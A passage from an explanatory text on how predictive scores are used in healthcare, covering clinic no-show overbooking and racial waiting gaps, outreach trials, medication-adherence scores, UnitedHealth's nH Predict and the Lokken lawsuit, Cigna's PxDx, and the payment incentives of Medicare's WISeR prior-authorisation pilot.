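| Beth and Dan | 36% | 10.8 minutes | 10.8 minutes | Beth or Dan |
| Anna and Beth | 54% | 16.2 minutes | 16.2 minutes | Anna or Beth |
| Anna and Carl | 81% | 24.3 minutes | 24.3 minutes | Anna or Carl |

The doctor's expected overtime equals the expected waiting, so pairing Beth with Dan is best on all three measures. It also means that Anna and Carl never wait. If Beth gets there, she has a 60% chance of finding Dan there too, and then an even chance of waiting half an hour. Nobody intended to treat her worse, but the clinic set the software to minimise waste, and it does that best by double-booking the patients who have the most trouble getting there.

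In *Overbooked and Overlooked* (2021), Samorani, Harris and colleagues studied this problem at a large specialty clinic where Black patients had a higher no-show rate. Standard scheduling systems minimise a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime. For the patients in the clinic's data, such systems made Black patients wait about 30% longer than others. Samorani told Healthcare Brew (*Black patients wait longer to see their doc*, 2023) that the no-show probability is "a little bit like a credit score". The comparison fits because a poor record leads to worse terms in both cases.

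The 30% figure comes from one clinic's patients. The gap elsewhere will depend on how much no-show rates differ between groups and how heavily each clinic overbooks. A health-technology specialist interviewed in WLRN's *The 'unintended consequences' of using AI in health insurance coverage decisions* repeated the figure as 33%.

### Changing the scheduling objective

The clinic could keep the same predictions and change the scheduler's objective. In the example, suppose the scheduler minimises the expected wait of whichever pair waits longer, Anna and Carl or Beth and Dan. It would then book Anna and Beth together at 10:00, and each pair would have an expected wait of 8.1 minutes. Under the original schedule, Beth and Dan had an expected wait of 10.8 minutes and Anna and Carl had none. Total waiting, idle time and overtime would each rise by 5.4 minutes.

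Samorani and colleagues made this change with racial groups in place of pairs. Their "race-aware" objective minimises the waiting time of the racial group that the scheduler expects to wait longest. It removed the gap at a cost close to that of the standard schedule, probably because a full clinic offers many more ways to arrange patients than three slots do. Their experiments also tried remedies that ignore race:

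| Method | Extra waiting for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard objective with individual predictions | about 30% | baseline |
| Same objective, predictions made without socio-economic inputs | 10% | 4% |
| Same objective, one average no-show rate for everybody | none | 14% |
| Minimise the waits of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the waits of the racial group expected to wait longest | no significant difference | 1% |

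Removing details such as postcode and employment helped, but a 10% gap remained because a patient's history of missed appointments still correlates with race. Changing the objective to protect a racial group was both fairer and more efficient than changing the inputs.

The race-aware schedule evens out average waits between racial groups, but it does not necessarily help people who find it hard to attend. A white patient with Beth's job and bus journey would still tend to get the crowded slot. Some clinics will also be reluctant to use race in scheduling at all.

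### Using the same score to help

A clinic could telephone Beth, offer her a lift or suggest a video appointment instead of double-booking her. The model, its target and its score would stay the same.

The action also determines how much harm a wrong prediction does. No-show models make many wrong predictions. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* tested one on 92,457 primary care patients and found an AUC of 0.58. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen absentee has a higher score than a randomly chosen attender, so guessing would achieve 0.5. The model predicted the overall number of absences almost exactly, but it was much worse at identifying which patients would be absent.

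*From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) reports a somewhat better model for predicting missed MRI scans at the University Hospital of Zurich, with an AUC of 0.65 in testing. Of the ten patients it ranked as most likely to miss a scan each week, 38% did so. If staff had telephoned all ten, the six or so who were coming anyway would have lost a minute each, but if staff had double-booked their slots, those patients would have risked a long wait. The harm of a false alarm, C1 in the treatment threshold described at the start, is therefore much higher for double-booking than for a call. A clinic that uses one cut-off for both is setting it wrongly for at least one of them.

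Results on whether the calls work are mixed. MetroHealth, a Cleveland health system, used a model in its Epic records to find adult patients with at least a 15% chance of missing an appointment. Between January and September 2022, its schedulers telephoned a random selection of them and offered transport or telehealth to anyone who mentioned an obstacle. Case Western Reserve University's announcement, *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023), reports that the no-show rate was 36% lower among Black patients who received calls than among Black patients who did not. The researchers said they had too few staff to call everyone and wanted the calls to reach the patients who most needed them. Because patients were selected at random, this is good evidence that the calls helped at that clinic, although the announcement gives only the relative reduction.

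The Zurich team found no such benefit in its nine-month trial, where 21.9% of patients assigned to receive calls missed their scans, against 22.0% of the control group. Staff reached only 158 of the 274 patients they called. Those who answered were less likely to miss their scans than those who did not (18.4% against 26.7%), but people who answer the phone may be more likely to attend anyway. The model had also become less accurate before the trial. Its AUC fell to 0.61 in a live test, partly because its most useful predictor, a missing reason for the appointment, had become rarer in the records. Callers reminded patients of their appointments and could answer routine questions, but they could not offer transport, which may explain part of the difference from Cleveland.

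Laverty, McCawley and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance*, followed an English hospital trust that bought a no-show model from an American supplier. The supplier had removed sex and ethnicity from the inputs after concerns about bias in the United States. Clerical staff were to telephone patients, starting with those at highest risk, and offer support such as transport or an interpreter. Three of the nine outpatient services in the first phase saw a statistically significant fall in missed appointments, but all three were also trying other ways to reduce them. In the second phase, one of four services saw a statistically significant fall, from 20.4% to 19.1%.

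The trust's problems were largely in carrying out the plan. In the first phase, services called between 3% and 39% of the patients they could have called. Some staff struggled with the software or did not see the calls as part of their job, and many were unsure whom to call and how often. In the one service with data by risk level, the fall in missed appointments was significant only among medium-risk patients. The high-risk group's rate went from 32.4% to 30.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients with the highest scores may need more than a phone call, so the patients a no-show model is best at finding may not be those a reminder helps most.

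These trials show that using a score to help patients can still achieve little. A clinic with time for ten calls needs to know which ten patients would come only if called. The Zurich researchers therefore suggest predicting both patients' risk of absence and how they will respond to a call.

### How the action changes the record

Predictions also affect the data that later models learn from, because a decision based on a model can change the outcome it predicts. Guerdan and colleagues include this effect in their account of proxy targets. Attendance can rise or fall depending on the action taken in response to the prediction.

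If a lift gets Beth to the clinic, the record shows an attendance and her next score falls. If the clinic double-books her instead and she waits an hour, she may decide that the next appointment is not worth losing a shift for. The record then shows another absence and her score rises. The Regulatory Review warns of this vicious circle, in which double-booking leads to missed appointments, which lead to more double-booking. The allegation about Epic's tool concerns a risk, and none of these studies followed patients over several visits to measure the strength of the effect.

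Routine accuracy checks would not easily reveal this feedback loop. When double-booking drives away patients who were predicted to miss appointments, the predictions come true and the model appears accurate. But the model appears inaccurate if outreach succeeds in getting those patients to attend. A manager who judged the two programmes by predictive accuracy would therefore keep the harmful one.

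### Predicted adherence to medicines

Adherence means taking a medicine as agreed with the prescriber. Insurers cannot watch patients swallow pills, so they usually estimate it from pharmacy claims. A common measure is the proportion of days covered:

proportion of days covered = days on which the patient had a supply of the medicine / days in the period

A patient who collects eight 30-day supplies over a year, with no overlap, has 240 days covered out of 365, or 66%. Anyone below 80% is commonly considered non-adherent. An adherence score forecasts the share of days a patient will have covered in the coming months. It typically uses past refills, age, diagnoses and the number of medicines the patient takes, and sometimes data from outside healthcare. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, launched a Medication Adherence Score in 2011 that used information such as home ownership and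 job stability.

A gap in refills has many possible causes. The patient with 66% coverage may have been unable to afford the other four months, or may have found the side effects intolerable. A doctor may have stopped the medicine in August because it was no longer needed. The patient may also have paid cash at a discount pharmacy, so the insurer received no claim. All four cases look the same in the refill record. Automatic refills can cause the opposite error, showing 100% coverage for a patient who isn't taking the medicine.

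The right help depends on why a patient stopped refilling a prescription. A patient who cannot pay needs a cheaper medicine, a patient with side effects needs a different one, and a patient whose doctor ended the treatment needs no help. A reminder call is useful mainly to people who forgot, unless the caller asks why the refills stopped and can act on the answer.

Outreach is the best-established use of these predictions. FICO promoted its score as a way to choose which patients should get reminders and follow-up. Private Medicare plans also have a financial reason to use outreach to help members stay on treatment, because Medicare's quality ratings have long included the share of members whose refills cover at least 80% of days for certain diabetes, blood-pressure and cholesterol medicines. But this measure rewards filled prescriptions, whether or not the patient takes the pills or still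 needs them.

The use of adherence scores in prescribing is more feared than documented. A low score could helpfully lead a doctor to choose a once-daily pill over one taken three times a day, but it could also lead the doctor to decide that an expensive drug would be wasted on the patient. Doctors have always made such guesses, but a numerical score could make them seem better supported than they are.

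The stakes are highest in organ transplantation. Transplant teams consider whether a candidate is likely to keep taking the drugs that prevent rejection, and they generally judge this from interviews, psychosocial assessments and medical history. Some fear that candidates will be refused a place on the waiting list because of a commercial adherence score, though this has not been documented. Such a mistake would be particularly hard to correct. Guerdan and colleagues point out that data show only the outcome of the option chosen, so if a team turned away a patient with a low score, nobody would learn whether that patient would have taken the drugs. Candidates who had once skipped refills because of the price could lose their chance of an organ, even if their insurance would now cover the drugs in full.

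### Why clinics still need forecasts

An empty appointment also harms patients, because someone else could have used it. *Overbooking Increases Patient Access at East Carolina University's Student Health Services Clinic* puts the cost of reduced access through no-shows at more than $400,000 a year for that clinic. Its team built an overbooking model that included the strain on staff when too many patients arrive, and the clinic credits overbooking with saving $95,000 a semester. A clinic that did not forecast attendance would leave doctors idle while other patients waited weeks for an appointment.

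But a clinic can forecast how many patients will come without using individual scores to decide who bears the risk of waiting. If one in five patients usually misses their appointment, it can book about 25 people for every 20 places and assign the shared slots at random or in rotation. In Samorani's experiments, ignoring individual differences made the schedule 14% worse. Some clinics could manage with that, but those that could not have reason to consider the race-aware objective or to start with outreach.

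Rotation does not solve the problem for organs. There are fewer organs than people who need them, and an organ that fails because the recipient stopped taking the drugs could have gone to a patient who might have kept it. Transplant teams therefore have to forecast adherence to some extent. Before they count a predicted problem against a candidate, they can still ask whether it has a remedy, such as help with the cost of drugs or with travel to check-ups.

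Clinics can apply the same order to appointments, calling patients first and double-booking afterwards. In Zurich, patients who answered the phone typically confirmed they were coming, and a few rescheduled. A clinic that has spoken to Beth on Monday knows more about whether she will come on Thursday than it could learn from her score. If she cannot come, it can offer her another day and give the whole slot to someone else.

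## How can a predicted length of stay become a limit on care?

nH Predict is a program that estimates how many days a patient will spend in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages post-acute care for Medicare Advantage insurers and that UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. As with a no-show score, the effect on patients depends on what an organisation does with the estimate. A family can use it to prepare for a parent's return home, and an insurer can use it to decide when to stop paying.

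Most public knowledge of how staff used nH Predict comes from four 2023 articles by Casey Ross and Bob Herman in STAT, a health news site. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints them. The reporters worked from internal documents, patients' records and interviews with former employees, most of whom spoke anonymously. UnitedHealth rejects their main conclusion, and a lawsuit over the same question is still open.

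### From the database to the appeal

While the patient is still in hospital, a naviHealth care coordinator, often a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnoses, age and living situation into a program. The coordinator also answers questions about daily life, such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon and how much help they need to reach the toilet. The program then looks for similar people in a database of about six million past patients. Within minutes it produces a report that estimates the patient's abilities, the hours of therapy they will need, their length of stay and a discharge date. Staff run the program again when the patient arrives at the nursing facility.

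The coordinator follows the patient's progress and collects the medical records. As the predicted date approaches, the coordinator either asks for more days or recommends that payment stop, and a doctor employed by naviHealth makes the final decision. In a training document, coordinators were told to mention the tentative discharge date on their first visit, so that a denial would not surprise the patient, and to raise it again 24 to 48 hours before the denial. The patient then receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, which gives the date payment ends. Anyone who stays longer must pay the facility unless they win an appeal.

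A fast appeal goes to an outside contractor that settles coverage disputes for Medicare, and later appeals can reach a judge. Even if the patient wins, the insurer can review the case again. One former case manager told STAT that a supervisor had instructed her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won. She said another denial nearly always followed, so a successful appeal might give the patient three or four more days. naviHealth replied that a second denial can be justified, for example if someone has since installed the wheelchair ramp the patient was waiting for.

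Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member in Wisconsin, broke her leg in 2020. Her doctor ordered her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks, but the algorithm predicted a 15-day stay. A couple of days after the predicted date, she received notice that payment had ended. Staff were still moving her with a hoist. She lost her first two appeals and stayed for nearly three months, at a cost of almost $40,000, before a judge ruled that the insurer should pay in full.

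### How an average becomes a limit

nH Predict bases its estimate on how long earlier patients stayed. The ideal target would be how long this patient needs skilled care. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the 2019 study of cost predictions, told STAT that length of stay "is not some biological variable", because it also depends on family support, the patient's home and what the patient can afford. Traditional Medicare, for instance, charges patients part of the cost after 20 days in a nursing facility. UnitedHealthcare itself told Senate investigators that this charge may lead people to choose care at home. A patient who left on day 20 to avoid the bill can look, in the records, like one who had recovered by then.

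Some past stays in the records were also too long, because nursing homes made money for decades by keeping patients longer than necessary. naviHealth told STAT that the database includes other Medicare Advantage members but would not describe its sources in detail. By late 2023 the company had published no study of the program's accuracy. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the estimates tend to be too long or too short, or for whom.

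Even an estimate that is exactly right on average makes a poor limit. Suppose the program predicts 10 days for each of ten patients with the same data, and they actually need 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 13, 16 and 21 days, a total of 100. An insurer that uses the estimate for planning can let all ten stay as long as they need. If it stops paying for everyone after day 10, six patients are unaffected, but the other four lose 21 days of care between them, including 11 for the patient with the slowest recovery.

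In one training document, naviHealth told case managers that if a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave, they should point out that the program had compared the patient with similar people across the country. The document then includes the question, "Why would this patient be any different?" Patients with the same diagnosis, age and abilities still recover at different speeds, and some of the reasons emerge only during the stay.

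naviHealth also gave its case managers a numerical target. According to the internal documents STAT obtained, the goal for 2022 was to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days, and for 2023 naviHealth narrowed it to less than 1%. The target applied to patients as a group. If the program allotted ten patients 100 days, together they could stay for 101. In principle this leaves room for slow recoveries, because short stays offset long ones. A case manager with the ten patients above would meet the target without cutting anyone off.

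A case manager's patients rarely balance out this evenly. If the patient who needs 4 days is replaced by one who needs 12, the total rises to 108 and the case manager has to cut seven days. One case manager told STAT of having 27 patients at a time. If 27 patients vary as much as the ten in the example, the standard deviation of their total stay is √27 × 5.1, or about 26 days, while the 1% margin on 270 predicted days is only 2.7 days. So even if the estimates are right on average, a case manager who let every patient stay as long as necessary would miss the 1% target about 46% of the time and the older 3% target about 38% of the time. Over 500 patients, the chance of missing the 1% target would still be about one in three.

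It therefore matters whether naviHealth applied the target to individual employees. A spokesperson said that the target used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and was not applied to any single patient's care. Across hundreds of thousands of patients, chance differences would almost disappear. But the 1% figure appeared in a document setting out one case manager's goals, and Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said her supervisor held her to it personally. naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, which included this target and deadlines for paperwork.

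The 2023 target also counted "short stays", including those of patients who soon went back to hospital. If a patient predicted to stay 10 days returned to hospital on day 3, the total would have fallen by seven days, making the target easier to meet because the patient had got worse.

Cutting stays short could also lower later predictions. If the insurer stopped paying on day 10 and every remaining patient left, the average stay for the ten patients would fall from 10 days to 7.9. Adding those stays to the database would shorten the estimate for similar patients. Nobody has shown that this has happened with nH Predict, and it would depend on which records naviHealth adds and how it uses them.

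### What UnitedHealth says

UnitedHealth says nH Predict is a guide that helps facilities and families see what care a patient may need, while medical directors decide on coverage using Medicare's criteria. It says naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care or reward employees for doing so.

Even if this accurately describes who signs each denial, the estimate could still have a great deal of influence. It set the date for the review, and the target gave case managers a reason not to ask for more time. How much influence it had depends on how carefully the doctors checked the cases. In internal messages from 2021, employees complained that doctors were ending payment for patients the employees had marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor replied that one doctor was not necessarily reading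 everything the staff wrote. A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trains its doctors to read all the documents in a case.

Several former employees thought the program itself was useful and blamed the way managers applied it. A shorter stay is not in itself evidence of harm, since most patients want to go home and leaving a facility lowers their risk of infection. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) cites research in which Medicare Advantage patients used less post-acute care than people in traditional Medicare and did as well or better, although such comparisons mostly use data from 2018 or earlier.

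Insurers save money when patients receive care at home instead of in a nursing facility. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* gives an average payment of $16,000 for a nursing-facility stay in traditional Medicare in 2023. The subcommittee put the average cost of 30 days of home health visits at about $1,900 in 2022. naviHealth also stood to gain from lower spending, because it originally offered insurers a deal to share the savings.

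### What the figures on denials show

The Senate subcommittee's majority staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The most striking figures, shown in the table, are the rates at which each insurer initially denied requests to admit patients to nursing facilities.

| Insurer | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
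| Humana | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's rate rose ninefold in three years. The subcommittee links the rise to naviHealth, which it says first managed these requests for a full year in 2022. But the rate had already increased fivefold by 2021. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, yet its rate in 2022 was half of UnitedHealthcare's and lower than in 2019.

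UnitedHealthcare's denial rate also rose for other kinds of post-acute care, from 43.6% to 71.4% for inpatient rehabilitation facilities and from 53.7% to 83.7% for long-term acute care hospitals. According to a declaration UnitedHealth filed in the lawsuit, naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either. If that is right, something else must have increased those denials, such as company policy, naviHealth's reviewers or other software, and the same cause may have affected denials for nursing facilities too.

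These figures also concern the decision to admit a patient, whereas the main complaint about nH Predict is that it determines when payment ends. It is disputed whether the program also influenced admissions. According to a company presentation from January 2022, a coordinator completes nH Predict "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement". UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it meant that the program decided admissions. But two current or former employees told STAT that naviHealth used the algorithm to screen admission requests until the summer of 2023.

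The subcommittee also found that in 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested an "auto authorization model" that shortened reviews and increased denials. According to the minutes, denials increased because of evidence that the original review had missed. In December 2022 employees discussed using machine learning to identify denials that patients were likely to appeal. The stated purpose was to make the right decision early, but the model would predict appeals rather than wrong decisions. It would direct attention to patients who were likely to complain and give a low score to a patient who had been wrongly denied care but was too ill to appeal.

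The report does not settle how much the technology contributed. It says the denial figures are troubling whether software or people made the decisions, and that informal pressure on employees is unlikely to show up in code or official documents. In Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*, a UnitedHealthcare spokesperson said the report mischaracterised both Medicare Advantage and the company's clinical practices.

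Two later reports from HHS OIG, the inspector general's office of the US health department, cover requests that 19 Medicare Advantage insurers and their contractors handled in June 2024. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that naviHealth processed half of all requests for admission to nursing facilities and denied 14% of those it processed. Insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients or their providers appealed. The companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found lower reversal rates for rehabilitation facilities (43%) and long-term hospitals (36%).

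The companies in these comparisons differ in their staff, training and written rules as well as their software. Insurers and contractors denied 40% of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in nursing homes, against 11% of requests from everyone else. STAT reported in December 2023 that naviHealth's written rules sent most of these residents' requests straight to its doctors, who, according to employees, usually refused them. naviHealth disputed this and said the cases needed a doctor because they were complex. It dropped the rules in November 2023, but in June 2024 its denial rate for residents was still nearly 50% higher than other insurers' (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026). Rules like these can keep patients out of skilled care without any prediction of how long they would stay.

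The most useful figures would be those on the notices that end payment. In the same July 2026 letter, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked UnitedHealthcare how many of these notices it had issued since 2023, how many patients had appealed and won, and how many of those patients had then received another notice. STAT found that fast appeals against the end of rehabilitation coverage rose from about 96,000 in 2020 to more than 227,000 in 2022 across all Medicare Advantage plans. Enrolment also grew in those years, and the totals do not show which notices followed an algorithm's estimate.

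### The "90% error rate"

The best-known figure about nH Predict is the "90% error rate" that the plaintiffs allege in their lawsuit, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI*. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* explains that this is the share of challenged denials that were later reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

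Suppose that means 0.2% of patients who received a denial. Out of 10,000 denials, 20 patients appeal and 18 win. Nobody has reviewed the other 9,980 cases. If a is the share of denials that patients appeal and r is the share of those appeals that succeed, and if every appeal reaches the right result, then:

a × r ≤ share of all denials that were wrong ≤ a × r + (1 − a)

Based on the complaint's figures, anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98% of denials could have been wrong. HHS OIG's figures for nursing-facility admissions narrow the range only a little. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of all denials, and insurers overturned 95% of the denials appealed, so between 17% and 99% of all denials were wrong.

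Patients who appeal are unlikely to be typical. Those with strong cases have more reason to try, which would make the reversal rate higher than the true rate of wrong denials. But some of the sickest patients have nobody to help them and do not appeal, however strong their case. Some appeals may also succeed because the provider sends records that the first reviewer never saw. For this reason, UnitedHealthcare employees discussed collecting better clinical information at the start. Even in these cases, the patient has to wait for care during the appeal.

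A sample of all denials gives a better estimate of the error rate, because it includes people who never appealed. In 2022 HHS OIG published a review of a sample of Medicare Advantage denials from 2019, which found, according to the Senate report, that 13% of the denied prior authorisation requests met Medicare's rules. That figure covers every type of care, and post-acute care was among the areas where wrongful denials were most likely. It cannot be applied directly to nH Predict, but it shows how far the reversal rate among appeals can be from the error rate among all denials.

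The 97% reversal rate for naviHealth is still serious, because every reversal meant that someone had to appeal to get care that the insurer then agreed to cover. But it was only slightly higher than the 95% rate for all insurers and contractors together. Neither rate measures the algorithm's accuracy. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the days nH Predict estimated with the days patients needed.

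### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023, his estate and another family sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota on behalf of a proposed class of patients.

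Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the claims because federal law overrides the state laws behind them. He let the plaintiffs continue with two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare's coverage documents state that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make claim decisions, and the plaintiffs allege that an algorithm made them instead. The case therefore depends on who made the decisions rather than on whether nH Predict's estimates were accurate.

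UnitedHealth asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota to consider whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' own cases before allowing any wider exchange of documents. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in the court's *Order* (2025). On 9 March 2026, she ruled on which documents the company had to hand over in the court's *Order* (2026).

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth need not produce |
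|---|---|---|
| The program | Documents on how it works, its development goals and expected benefits, and whether its purpose was to replace doctors' decisions; the names of its developers | Its data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and on projected savings from those claims | General figures for the companies' value, revenue and profit |
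| Staff | Performance, pay and disciplinary documents for post-acute care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations | Disciplinary records for all naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict and its members' names; documents on government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Policies | Policies and training for nursing-facility claims since 2017 | Policies for rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals |

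The development goals and projected savings that UnitedHealth must disclose should show what the company hoped the program would achieve, and the staff records should show whether it penalised coordinators for going over the predicted days. But without the program's data and rules, the plaintiffs' experts cannot rerun it to see whether it gives some patients too little time. Elkins was not persuaded that the data and rules had any bearing on a contract claim. She also left open whether nH Predict is used to decide coverage, which UnitedHealth denies, because that is a question for a later stage of the case.

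The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the plaintiffs' deadline for disclosing their expert evidence for treating the case as a class action from 15 May to 14 September 2026. On 10 August, UnitedHealth Group's *Notice of Hearing on Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) gave notice that the company would ask to add a "filed-rate" defence to its formal answer to the complaint. The filed-rate doctrine generally prevents courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator.

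The defence matters because the plaintiffs argue that class members overpaid for their insurance when UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny claims. In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed on 17 August, they object that the deadline for amendments had passed more than a year earlier and that their original complaint already set out the overpayment theory. At that point the court had not decided whether the case could go ahead as a class action or whether UnitedHealth had broken its contracts.

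### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit over a much simpler tool called PxDx. It compares the procedure on a bill with the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for that procedure, and picks out claims that do not match. It does not forecast recovery. According to the complaint, as described by HEALTH CARE un-covered, Cigna's doctors could then deny these claims in batches, at a rate of about one per second. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to approve a class of 3 million people. The two tools have little in common technically, but both lawsuits concern whether a doctor's approval amounts to a medical decision when software has already picked out the claim or the discharge date. In the Cigna case, the alleged speed is itself evidence, because nobody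 can read a patient's records in a second. The *Lokken* plaintiffs have to show how doctors used an estimate that UnitedHealth says was only a guide, so their case depends heavily on the documents about staff targets and training.

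## What changes when a supplier is paid from savings or sales?

The staff targets behind nH Predict became public only because reporters obtained internal documents, but the rule that decides what technology companies earn in a newer Medicare pilot is public. The pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It extends prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, where doctors have seldom needed it. One company in each state uses AI and its own clinicians to check requests for 13 kinds of service, including epidural steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that do not heal. If a company refuses a request and the refusal stands, the company earns a share of what Medicare would have paid.

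Medicare's regular contractors also review some claims. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, pays them for the cost of the reviews, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office. Contractors paid this way have no financial reason to prefer refusals to approvals, but a WISeR company does, however accurately its software predicts whether a request meets Medicare's rules.

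### The payment formula

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the calculation for each refused request:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is Medicare's average spending in the area on visits that include the service, excluding the patient's share of the bill. The discount is the share of the state's 2025 claims for that service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary. CMS deducts it because Medicare would have saved that money anyway. The quality multiplier depends on the company's score for accuracy, speed and similar measures. It is 100% for a score of at least 85, 95% for 60 to 84, and 90% for anything lower.

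According to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), Medicare paid an average of $17,200 for a visit involving a nerve stimulator in 2024. If that is the benchmark, the discount is 5% and the supplier receives the full quality score, a refusal that stands earns the supplier $17,200 × 0.95 × 0.25 × 1, or $4,085.

| What happens to the request | What the company earns |
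|---|---|
| The company approves it | Nothing |
| The company refuses it and the refusal stands | $4,085 |
| The company refuses it, then approves a resubmission sent within 120 days | Nothing |
| The company refuses it, and Medicare pays the claim after an appeal | Nothing (CMS takes back the $4,085 if it has already paid) |

The company also pays for every review, so it loses a little money on each approval. If a doctor treats the patient without asking first, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays. If the company denies the claim, its payment is calculated with the same formula, using the amount denied instead of the benchmark.

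The benchmark is sometimes a poor proxy for savings. A New Jersey doctor told KFF Health News that by the time a patient's back procedure was approved, the patient had gone to hospital for more expensive care (published by CBS News as *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*). If the company had refused that request, the formula would have counted the full price of the procedure as savings, even though Medicare's spending had gone up. Companies may also refuse a request because of technical errors or missing documents. If nobody resubmits it, the company can earn as much from that refusal as from one that spares a patient a useless operation.

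### How far the safeguards offset the incentive

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. CMS audits decisions, pays only once per patient and service, and takes back the payment if an appeal succeeds.

Losing the payment leaves a company roughly where it would have been if it had approved the request at once. Let P be the payment for a refusal that stands, q the chance that someone gets the refusal reversed, and c the extra cost to the company of handling the reversal. Compared with approving the request, the company can expect to gain:

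(1 − q) × P − q × c

If P is $4,085, c is $100 (an invented figure) and doctors get nine in ten refusals reversed, the company still gains an average of $318.50 per refusal. Refusing becomes unprofitable only when the chance of reversal rises above P / (P + c), or about 98%. For a cheap service that earns the company $100 per refusal, the break-even point is 50%. Recovering the payment therefore deters refusals of expensive services much less than refusals of cheap ones.

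Much depends on how persistent doctors are. Resubmitting a request is easier than appealing, and a pain clinic that depends on these procedures for its income has good reason to try again. But persistence cannot be assumed, since most nursing-facility denials in Medicare Advantage were not appealed.

A company can receive only one payment per patient and service, so refusing the same request five times earns no more than refusing it once, and the company has to pay for five reviews. This gives it a reason to decide correctly the first time, at least when it expects the doctor to persist. Under the participant guide, however, a request sent more than 120 days after the first decision counts as new, so approving it does not cancel the payment for the original refusal, and refusing it could apparently earn a second payment.

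The quality multiplier is a mild penalty. A low score cuts payments by only 5% to 10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot. A company with the lowest multiplier can earn as much as one with the full multiplier if about 11% more of its refusals stand (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11). CMS can also withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot, and these powers probably matter more. But CMS has to find the errors first, and in 2026 House Democrats were still asking when it would share the findings of its first audit (Becker's, *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

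Clinician review is most useful when the clinician has time to read the file and is free to disagree with the software. The participant guide requires the clinician to confirm that a refused request fails Medicare's criteria, but it does not specify how long that should take. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* argue that busy clinicians often defer to AI. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told KFF Health News that a reviewer refused a spinal procedure because of numbness, even though he had documented four times that the patient had none. The head of Humata Health, the company responsible for Oklahoma, said he had not heard of any AI hallucinations. A careful second reader should have caught this mistake, whether a person or a program made it.

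CMS has also limited whom the companies can review. From July 2026, they were due to start exempting doctors who had made at least ten requests and had at least 90% of them approved. A company may lower the 90% threshold but not raise it. Companies earn nothing from exempt doctors' requests, so without this rule they would have a reason to keep reviewing the most reliable doctors. But the company's own decisions determine who reaches the threshold, which weakens the rule.

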